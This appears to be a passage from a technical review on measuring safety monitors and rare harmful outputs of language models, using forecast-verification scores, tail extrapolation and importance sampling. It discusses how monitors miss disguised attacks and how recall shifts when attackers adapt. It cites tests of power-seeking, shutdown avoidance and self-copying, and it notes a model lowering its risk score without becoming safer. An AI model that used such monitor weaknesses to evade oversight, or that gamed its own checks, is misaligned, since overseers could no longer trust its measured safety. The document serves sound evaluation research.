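They report claimed scores of about 0.7 for the best existing systems on M-class flares, and say that operational systems barely reach 0.5 on X-class flares. The X-class TSS of 0.64 is less impressive than it looks, because it requires an alarm on about 800 of the 2,018 days. At that alarm rate, it implies recall close to 100% and a false-alarm rate of about 36%. If, for illustration, 60 of the days had an X-class flare, precision would be at most 7% and R(u) at least 0.93.

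The alarm rate is so high because of the score, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. Baggio and Muzy point out that this score is highest when the forecaster raises an alarm whenever the probability of an event exceeds the base rate. If 1 in 100,000 outputs were harmful, a monitor tuned this way would flag every output that was even slightly more likely than average to be harmful.

Bobbia and Stoev warn that a high TSS can hide poor precision, and that a forecast with as many alarms as events may have a low TSS. They recommend plotting precision and the share of missed events against the alarm rate. Their printed formula for precision is the one for recall, presumably by mistake, because they describe precision and missed events as rising together. The reported maximum scores are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from choosing the best alarm rate on the test data. The study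 is good evidence that the method can rank days usefully, but weaker evidence that it outperforms the other methods.

### Lessons for monitors, and limits of the analogy

Weather services no longer rely on a single score for the rarest events. Haiden (2014), in *Verification of extreme events in numerical weather prediction*, suggests using the SEDI for events that occur once or twice a year and studying the most extreme ones case by case. A safety team could similarly compute scores for moderately severe outputs, which are common enough to count, and investigate each known case of the worst harm. The reversals for GraphCast and FuXi show why good scores at the moderate level can't replace those investigations.

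The analogy is weakest when outcomes are missing. A rain gauge records a storm whether or not anyone forecast it, so forecasters can count their misses. A safety team that labels only flagged outputs finds no misses, so the EDS, the EDI and the SEDI would all be 1 for any monitor with at least one hit and one false alarm. The critical success index would at least reduce to precision. The weighted sample of unflagged outputs described earlier is therefore even more necessary for the newer scores than for R(u).

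Weather also doesn't adapt to the forecaster, whereas people seeking harmful answers can change their methods once a monitor blocks them. Ferro and Stephenson defend measures based on recall and the false-alarm rate on the condition that the events in the sample represent those in the population, and such changes can break that condition. Suppose the working classifier catches 90% of ordinary attacks but only 10% of disguised ones. If half the attackers switch to disguises, recall falls from 90% to 50% and the EDI from 0.97 to 0.82, with no change in the classifier or the base rate. A score measured on last month's attacks may then be a poor estimate of the score on next month's.

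This objection applies less to harms without an attacker, such as a chatbot confirming a distressed user's delusion. Those users aren't trying to evade the monitor, so its past recall is a better guide to its future recall, although recall can still change when the company updates the chatbot.

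## Experiments on language models: do harmful outputs have the tails the theory assumes?

Most measurements of harm from language models are probabilities or scores between 0 and 1, unlike rainfall and river discharge, which have physical units and no obvious upper limit. Researchers have fitted tails to two of these measurements. One is the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a given query makes a model produce a target behaviour, and the other is a classifier's score for a single output, such as its toxicity. An elicitation probability measures how often a query leads to harm, not how severe the harm is, so it can't replace a measure of severity. Analysts can still use it to rank queries and raise the threshold to study those increasingly likely to cause harm.

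### Forecasting the riskiest query

A developer who tests a model on 1,000 queries, with one answer each, may see no harmful answers and still not know what to expect from a million queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability p. Their forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score is −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 at 1% and 0.4 at 50%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.
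2. Fit a straight line, log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative.
3. Extend the line. One query in n should score above −(log n + b)/a. (Their paper prints log n − b, apparently a sign slip.)

If the line is straight, −log p for the riskiest query falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the line puts the riskiest query in 100 at one in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 at one in 10,000. The number of zeros drops from six to four, and it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries:

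| Riskiest query in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of its key word, rather than of any harmful answer. For misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and the model copying itself elsewhere. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 500,000, and compared the results with a normal distribution fitted to all the scores.

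The errors below are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, harmful key words | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output in deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
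| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. In that test 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The average error fell with larger samples, from about 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The line's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

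The error of 0.06 for misaligned choices is less impressive than it looks because many of those probabilities were already high, which left little room for error. When no system prompt in the sample raised the probability above one half, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the normal distribution.

In a smaller test that came closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. The average error was 0.17, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the highest probability would pass one half. Many, but not all, of the tails looked straight on their plots.

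The comparison with the normal distribution supports forecasting from the highest scores in a sample, but it can't establish that the logarithm of the tail of elicitation probabilities stays straight, as the method assumes. Extreme value theory proves that the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, can only approach one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family by analogy with the power laws that relate a model's training loss to computing power, which is a reasonable guess but not a derivation. Belonging to that family doesn't guarantee a straight line either, because the normal distribution also belongs to it and the logarithm of its tail bends downwards. Their line did better than the normal distribution at least partly because it was fitted to only the ten highest scores, while the normal distribution was fitted to all of them.

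They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, but people trying to misuse a model would change their queries after each failure.

### Where the straight line fails

The same forecast was too low for all eleven models when Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested it on real prompts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took 85,601 WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. They then used a sample of 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability in a large set. At the deployment size where the forecast was worst for each model, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

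One cause is that the sample can miss a rare kind of prompt. If 1 prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from prompts without the trick, so a curve fitted to those scores can't account for it.

A curved tail causes errors in either direction. Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to samples of three sizes from a similar collection and extended it tenfold each time, using the offensive-word score for the model Qwen3-0.6B. They measured errors in units of the tail's local slope:

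| Prompts in the sample | Average forecast error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.5 (too low) |
| 5,000 | +0.35 (slightly too high) |
| 25,000 | +3.4 (too high) |

The last error is somewhat inflated because Schwarzer and Niekum drew the 250,000 "deployment" prompts with replacement from a collection of only 121,097, so no prompt riskier than the riskiest one in that collection could appear. Even so, the change of sign is hard to reconcile with a single straight tail. They suspect that this score flattens near an upper limit, as response length and a toxicity score also appear to, but they say their checks don't settle it.

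They propose changing the model to make the forecasts more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small sample and a large deployment set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the sample, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. A mask blocked adjustments that would have improved the forecast by making a prompt riskier.

The main language test was a game in which the model had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On seven passwords held out from training, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary training against leaks. The highest leak probability also fell, by a factor of about 10^40.

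In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for reward did about as well, reducing it by a factor of 15. When Schwarzer and Niekum added a correction learned from the training tasks, the factors rose to 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

A model can be easy to forecast and still be unsafe. In a version of the password game without the mask, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest leak probability rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. A model may also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of their 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none.

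Results on natural prompts are weaker. The first training runs broke the models, which then replied mostly with asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence. A gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. It is encouraging that training can straighten a tail, but the need for such training implies that tails aren't generally straight without it.

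### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

The forecasts above need an elicitation probability for each query, which may be too small to measure by sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied an early version of this problem in transformers with one to four layers. They estimated how often random inputs make a chosen token (a word or part of a word) the model's top prediction. They found the true probabilities by running about 4 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

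Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that produces the rare output more often, then corrects for the change with weights. Extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and uses its tail to estimate the rare output's probability. In the experiments, both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Importance sampling requires no assumption about the tail's shape, but it fails if the search finds no input that produces the output.

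*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that the best method also depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. The paper's own method usually performed best when underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the strongest extrapolation method from the earlier study could perform best, because it tends to overestimate. Any single ranking of the methods therefore assumes a particular weighting of the two errors, as it does with misses and false alarms.

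Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to full answers from chatbots. They first asked five models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times, without disguising the questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose its most likely words. With 10,000 random answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

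To avoid so much sampling, they made a less safe copy of each model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. They drew answers from the copy and gave each one a weight:

weight = probability of the answer under the original model ÷ probability under the copy

The estimated probability of harm is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of answers drawn. The copy must produce harm often but stay close to the original model, or a few answers with huge weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore mixed the copy with the original, or switched back to the original partway through an answer, and chose the settings using a tenth of the questions.

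The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The comparison didn't test estimates much below this probability, because a brute-force run of 10,000 answers would contain only one harmful answer on average, and questions for which it found none were left out. One estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of sampling could confirm.

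Small changes in wording had large effects. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 28%. A team that tests one wording per topic may therefore miss most of the risk.

Angell and colleagues also predicted the highest risk among unseen queries, and the predictions fitted well. But their task was much easier than the hundredfold forecasts above. They split 7,725 rewordings at random, 30% for estimation and 70% for testing, so the test set was only a little over twice as large as the estimation set, and almost every test query had a rewording of the same question in the estimation set.

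Logit-path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, estimates the rate of harmful outputs by extending a fitted line instead of using the weights. It mixes the model's logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities for the next token, with those of a less safe version in several proportions. It measures the harm rate in mixtures where harm is common, then extends the trend in the logarithm of that rate back to the original model. The trend is roughly straight in practice, but no theorem guarantees this, and it describes how the harm rate changes between two models, not the tail of a severity distribution.

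Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed a version that needs labelled outputs from only one mixture. It estimates the slope from the token probabilities of the failures among those outputs. They tested it on insecure code from versions of Qwen3-8B, at failure rates down to a few in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts.

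Their results also show how importance sampling can fail. On one coding task, the sample from the mixture contained none of the failing programs found in the direct count. The weighted estimate was only 1.3% of the true rate, while the line's estimate was 31% too high. On the same task, with a version of the model saved earlier in training, the sample contained most of the failing programs. The weighted estimate was 32% too high, and the line gave five times the true rate. A team can learn how complete its sample was only by doing the compute-intensive direct count.

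Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without using the unsafe one. They pause the model partway through its answers, sort the partial answers into groups, copy some from promising groups, drop some from crowded groups, and adjust the weights to compensate. They prove that the estimate is right on average however they choose the groups, though poorly chosen groups make it noisier.

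These methods could help estimate the base rate and a monitor's recall, which are both hard to measure, as discussed in earlier sections. Suppose a steered copy produces 500 answers, of which 200 are bluntly harmful with a weight of 0.0001 each and 50 are subtly harmful with a weight of 0.0006 each. The total weight is 0.05, so the estimated probability of harm is 0.05 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. A monitor that flags every blunt answer and no subtle one catches 80% of the harmful answers in the sample but only 40% by weight, which is its estimated recall on the original model. Both estimates leave out any kind of harmful answer that the copy never writes. The team would still have to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic.

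### Comparing the tails of four models

None of this work measures how severe the outputs are. Zhou (2026) comes closer in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* by testing whether models with similar average toxicity can differ in the shape of their tails. Four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts from a standard toxicity benchmark. Detoxify, a text classifier, scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1.

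Zhou describes the shape by a number ξ (xi). For a heavy tail, ξ is 1/α, where α is the tail index used in earlier sections. It is 0 for tails that fall like an exponential and negative for many tails with an upper limit. Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five checks:

- The two models' average scores must be practically equal.
- Their averages over the worst tenth of outputs must be practically equal too.
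- Each model needs at least 500 outputs above the threshold.
- A generalized Pareto distribution must fit those outputs.
- The estimate of ξ must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points.

Two models that met all five would count as different if their estimates of ξ differed by more than 0.10 and their confidence intervals didn't overlap.

A pilot by Zhou shows why the minimum sample matters. It used 2,000 prompts to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a copy that had random noise in its inputs. The Pareto distribution fitted both, and the estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28. But only 100 outputs lay above the threshold. With n outputs above the threshold, the standard error of such a difference is about (1 + ξ) × √(2/n), or 0.26 here, so the difference was barely more than one standard error from zero. With 30,000 prompts, it shrank to 0.009.

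With the threshold at the 95th percentile of the Detoxify scores, all four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.91 and 1.21, but the Pareto distribution fitted only one of them. For Mistral-Nemo, moving the threshold to the 99th percentile changed the estimate of ξ from 1.21 to −1.01. Many of that model's most toxic outputs had scores close to 1, so the upper limit of the scale cut off the tail.

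Zhou then converted each score s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, the Pareto distribution now fitted all four models, and the estimates were between −0.18 and 0, so the tails were no longer heavy.

The light tails found on the logit scale don't show that toxicity itself has a light tail, so Zhou is only partly right to conclude that the true tails are light and the heavy ones were an artefact of the upper limit. Most Detoxify scores in this test were far below 1. The logit of a small score s is almost the same as log s, and taking logarithms turns any power-law tail into an exponential one. The scores may therefore have followed something like a power law over their middle range before reaching the limit.

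One pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, passed at the 97th percentile, with a difference of 0.139, but failed when Zhou applied the stability check. Zhou writes that Qwen's estimate moved by more than 0.05 at both neighbouring thresholds. The published values at the 97th and 99th percentiles, 0.008 and −0.004, differ by only 0.012, so the rejection must depend on the 95th.

No pair passed the final comparison, at the 99th percentile. Only the same two models were similar enough on average to be eligible, and their difference was 0.095, just below the required 0.10. Zhou chose the 99th percentile after seeing the data. It also leaves only about 300 outputs per model, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500, so strictly speaking no pair was eligible. The standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so the data are compatible with no difference and with one of 0.2.

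A second method, which scored text by its improbability under another model, did no better. The Pareto distribution did not fit any of the four models' scores at any of three thresholds. The study gives convincing evidence that a careless analysis will find differences in tail shape that aren't there, but only weak evidence that the models' tails have the same shape.

### One set of outputs on three scales

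A score between 0 and 1 can't be regularly varying, because the probability of exceeding any level above 1 is zero. An analyst can remove the limit by transforming the score, but how heavy the tail is then depends on the transformation. Suppose a classifier's scores, s, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The odds are s/(1 − s), and the logit is the logarithm of the odds.

| Share of outputs above the level | Score | Logit | Odds |
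|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 | 9.2 | 9,999 |

Every column has the same outputs in the same order, but the score has an upper limit, the logit has an exponential tail, and the odds have a regularly varying tail with index 1. The index would be one half for the squared odds and 2 for their square root. The tail of elicitation probabilities also depends on the scale used. If the line of Jones and colleagues is exactly straight, their score ψ has an exponential tail, while 1 ÷ (−log p) has a regularly varying tail, whose index would be about 5.7 in the example at the start of this section.

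The risk at a fixed level, R(u), doesn't depend on whether outputs are measured by score or by odds. An output with a score above 0.99 also has odds above 99, so the hits, misses and false alarms stay the same. Recall at matched alarm rates and the coefficient of tail dependence, η, don't change either, because they depend only on the order of the outputs.

The limit of R(u) also stays the same if the analyst converts both the alarm thresholds and the severity levels. Converting only one can make a good monitor look worthless, as in the earlier case where the score was severity to the power 2/3.

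The conditional risk is more sensitive, because Legrand and colleagues set its lower level v at a fraction of u. Suppose u is the level that 1 output in 1,000 exceeds, and v is half of u. On each scale, "half" picks out a different set of outputs, and a monitor that raises matched alarms at random gets a different conditional risk:

| Scale | Level u | Half of u | Share of outputs above half of u | Conditional risk of random alarms |
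|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.999 | 0.4995 | 1 in 2 | 0.999 |
| Logit | 6.9 | 3.45 | 1 in 33 | 0.98 |
| Odds | 999 | 499.5 | 1 in 500 | 0.67 |

A team can avoid this by defining both levels as shares of outputs, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, instead of as values on a scale chosen for convenience.

The theorem about harm that a classifier can't predict also depends on the scale used to measure severity, but this dependence is less damaging. The theorem assumes that severity is the sum of a predictable part and an independent part with a heavier, regularly varying tail. Quantities that add on the logit scale multiply on the odds scale, so the assumption may hold on one and fail on the other. If it holds on at least one increasing transformation of the severity score, the conclusion applies to the same events on all of them. A light tail or an upper limit on a particular score is therefore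 not enough to dismiss the theorem.

No transformation can restore distinctions that are missing from the original scores. The judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful answers has only five possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, so R(u) has no limit to approach, as with a yes-or-no label. Detoxify's scores are continuous, but Zhou gives three examples that all scored between 0.995 and 0.998: a violent threat in a story, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument between passengers. The logit scale spreads these scores out from about 5.3 to 6.1, but the rant and the threat differ by only 0.0005 on the original scale, and nothing suggests that this difference measures how harmful they are.

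## Published tests of safety classifiers, recomputed at realistic base rates

Developers of safety classifiers usually publish recall, the false-alarm rate, or a summary of the two, measured on test sets in which harm is common. Recall and the false-alarm rate determine R(u) at any base rate, as long as both stay the same in deployment. We can therefore estimate how these classifiers would score, and whether their ranking would change, if harm were much rarer.

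### Four studies from three companies

Running a second language model over all traffic is expensive, so several companies have turned to probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations a model already produces. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes at Anthropic on requests for help with biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They trained the probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on about 6,500 harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones that included many borderline cases. The best probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. Retraining only the model's last layer did about as well as a classifier a quarter of the model's size.

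Anthropic's next system used a probe to screen all traffic and a larger classifier to recheck what the probe flagged. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested its components on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people who try to break a model's safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of live traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

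*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google, 2026) compares probes with Gemini models prompted to act as judges in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The tests used four sets of harmless prompts and five sets of attacks, and some prompts were close to a million tokens long. Google drew on this work for the probes it now runs on Gemini.

The newest of the four studies, Reflection AI's *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), describes the Iris Cyber Probe (ICP), which scores every token that the company's Beam model reads or writes. The test set has 6,282 agent runs, of which 2,828 (45%) contain harm. The researchers set a strict threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless runs in a separate validation set, and a lenient one to flag at most 5%. A language model supplied the labels,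 and passages on which its answers conflicted were excluded from scoring. This probably makes every monitor look better, because it removes the most ambiguous cases.

### Why the area under the ROC curve can mislead

An ROC curve shows how recall and the false-alarm rate change together as the threshold moves. The area under it, AUROC, gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. A monitor that blocks answers has to operate at false-alarm rates below 0.1%, which are a thousandth of that range, so its performance there can change its AUROC by at most 0.001.

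Suppose monitor A scores half of all harmful outputs above every harmless one, but scores the other half no differently from harmless outputs. Its AUROC is 0.75. Monitor B's scores are normally distributed for both harmful and harmless outputs, with equal spread and means far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.95.

| False-alarm rate | Recall of A (AUROC 0.75) | Recall of B (AUROC 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
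| 10% | 55% | 85% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.001% | 50% | 3% |

Monitor B is much better for a team that can tolerate false alarms on a tenth of its traffic, and monitor A is much better for automatic blocking.

A milder version of this reversal appears in one of Alfano and colleagues' tests, which used 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. ICP had the highest AUROC of the six monitors, 0.962, but all three general-purpose language models scored higher when the area under the curve was measured only at false-alarm rates below 10%.

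A threshold can also stop working with little or no change in AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score rises by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but a fixed threshold flags more outputs. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports this kind of problem in probes left unchanged when the underlying model was updated. False-alarm rates shifted while AUROC changed little, so a check based on AUROC missed most of the failures. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

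Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-alarm rates, and recall at a single false-alarm rate too noisy. They average recall over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. Monitors A and B tie at 0.51 on this measure. It is fairer to A, but it still excludes false-alarm rates below 0.1%, including the 0.05% at which Anthropic's later system flagged live traffic.

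### From recall and false-alarm rate to R

Let p be the base rate, H the recall and F the false-alarm rate. Hits make up a share pH of all outputs, and false alarms a share (1 − p)F. The outputs with an event or an alarm are all the harmful ones plus the false alarms, so

R = 1 − pH ÷ (p + (1 − p)F)

For the working classifier from the first section, p is 1 in 100,000, H is 0.9 and F is 0.1%. The formula gives R = 1 − 0.000009 ÷ 0.00101 = 0.991, as before. If we treated Anthropic's 1.4% attack success rate as a miss rate, recall would rise to 98.6%, but R would fall only to 0.990.

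When harm is much more common than false alarms, 1 − R is close to H, so recall determines the ranking. When harm is much rarer than false alarms, 1 − R is close to p × H/F. The ranking then depends only on H/F, because the base rate p is the same for every monitor. Halving the false-alarm rate therefore improves 1 − R as much as doubling recall.

A ranking can therefore change between a balanced test set and deployment, then stay the same as harm becomes even rarer. The table below applies the formula to whole agent runs in Alfano and colleagues' data. "Global attention" is a probe that takes more compute, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are general-purpose language models. The 45% base rate comes from the test set, and the other three are assumptions.

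| Monitor and threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | R at 45% | R at 1% | R at 0.1% | R at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICP, lenient | 94.1% | 5.44% | 0.118 | 0.853 | 0.983 | 0.99983 |
| ICP, strict | 80.2% | 0.98% | 0.207 | 0.593 | 0.926 | 0.99918 |
| Global attention, strict | 77.3% | 0.64% | 0.233 | 0.527 | 0.895 | 0.99879 |
| Kimi K3, strict | 64.9% | 1.22% | 0.361 | 0.706 | 0.951 | 0.99947 |
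| DeepSeek, strict | 40.1% | 0.46% | 0.601 | 0.724 | 0.928 | 0.99913 |

The lenient version of ICP falls from first place to last, and the strict version overtakes it once the base rate drops below about 20%. DeepSeek rises from last place to second, although it misses 60% of harmful runs.

DeepSeek's rise is mostly due to its threshold. Randomly discarding about half of the strict ICP's alarms would lower its false-alarm rate to 0.46%, the same as DeepSeek's, and its recall to 38%, almost the same as DeepSeek's. Raising ICP's threshold should do better, because it would discard the least suspicious alarms instead of random ones. DeepSeek's false-alarm rate is also based on only about 16 flagged runs, too few to be sure that DeepSeek ranks above ICP.

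Google's figures show a different kind of reversal. The next table assumes a base rate of 0.1% and combines the false-alarm rate on everyday prompts with recall on attacks of similar length. AlphaEvolve, Google's automated search system, found the design of one probe. Kramár and colleagues selected the "rolling-window probe" for further experiments.

| Monitor | Short prompts: false-alarm rate, recall | R | Long prompts: false-alarm rate, recall | R |
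|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1%, 90.3% | 0.55 | 1.72%, 95.2% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2%, 84.0% | 0.72 | 0.2%, 86.6% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3%, 91.4% | 0.77 | 0.7%, 93.9% | 0.88 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7%, 91.4% | 0.89 | 1.23%, 97.0% | 0.93 |

The AlphaEvolve probe is the best of the four on short prompts and the worst on long ones. Both rankings would be the same at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, so a company choosing between these monitors needs to know the mix of prompt lengths in its traffic more than the exact base rate.

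Kramár and colleagues rank the monitors by a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on everyday prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless prompts about cybersecurity. These weights are explicit, but they apply to rates, not counts, so the number of false alarms that one more caught attack justifies depends on the base rate. With a ratio of 10 to 1 between the first two weights, that number is about 100 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 10,000 at 1 in 100,000.

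The published averages also appear to use a weight of 2 for missed attacks instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall from second place to fourth.

### False-alarm rates that change with the traffic

These calculations use each monitor's false-alarm rate on its test set, but the rate in deployment could be several times higher or lower. Alfano and colleagues report that the strict ICP had 92.1% recall and a 0.21% false-alarm rate on synthetic runs, but 72.7% recall and a 1.32% false-alarm rate on runs from deployment. At an assumed base rate of 0.1%, R is 0.70 using the synthetic figures and 0.95 using the deployment figures. That gap is larger than any between the strict monitors in the earlier table at the same base rate.

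Even the deployment runs can't be a random sample of ordinary use, since 45% of them contain harm. The strict ICP flagged only 0.09% of a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions.

Flag rates also vary between collections of public chatbot conversations. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set two earlier Anthropic systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the systems refused less of production traffic, 0.073% and 0.038%.

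Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's approach, reported 0.38% more refusals on 5,000 random conversations, or about 19 conversations. In Alfano and colleagues' test on coding sessions, the language models flagged no sessions at the strict setting. If such a model had 90% recall and truly never raised a false alarm, R would be 0.10 at any base rate. But no false alarms in 3,217 sessions is compatible with a rate of 0.12%, which would make R 0.993 at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A team would need about 300,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000.

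The false-alarm rate can depend on the base rate. Alfano and colleagues divide each run into chunks, such as a request or a tool call. The lenient ICP flagged 21.0% of harmless chunks in runs that also contained harm, but only 0.80% in entirely harmless runs. Its overall rate of 10.8% is high partly because harmful runs are common in the test set. If harm were rare, 0.80% would be the better figure to put in the formula. Some of the 21.0% may not be false alarms, since the researchers reviewed the flagged chunks and found that many seemed harmful despite their labels.

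### Blocking, second checks and human review

For automatic blocking, a team needs to decide how many harmless answers it will refuse, then look for the highest recall within that limit. R weighs recall against false refusals in a way that may not suit the harm. Of Anthropic's two most recent systems, the older refused 0.036% of production traffic and the newer 0.050%. The newer one is more robust, since red-teamers found about 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for its predecessor. Suppose the refusal rates are false-alarm rates and the base rate is 1 in 100,000. If the older system's recall is above 73%, it has the lower R even if the newer one catches every harmful output. But a company worried about biological weapons would probably accept 14 more refusals per 100,000 queries for the extra protection.

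When alarms only trigger a second check, the first monitor's R is nearly meaningless. Anthropic's probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so at the same base rate its R is at least 0.9998 even with perfect recall. But the second classifier clears about 99% of those alarms. The first monitor should be judged by its recall, because the second classifier never checks what the first one misses. It should also be judged by the share of traffic it passes on, because that determines how much computation the second classifier needs. R is more useful for the combined system.

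Anthropic and Google use second checks differently. Anthropic's probe clears low scores and escalates everything else. Google's probe classifies prompts with very low or very high scores itself and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower average error than using either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. A probe that blocks prompts by itself also needs a low false-alarm rate at its upper threshold.

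*SIRF* (2026) describes a content-risk system that rechecks accounts already flagged by a simpler model. It escalates clear violations, releases clearly good users and leaves the rest to the existing process. For the ambiguous "gray" class, none of the tested models had recall above about 19% at 95% precision, a weakness that a single score for the whole system would not show. *SIRF* therefore recommends routing such cases to another process instead of trying to find a good threshold for them.

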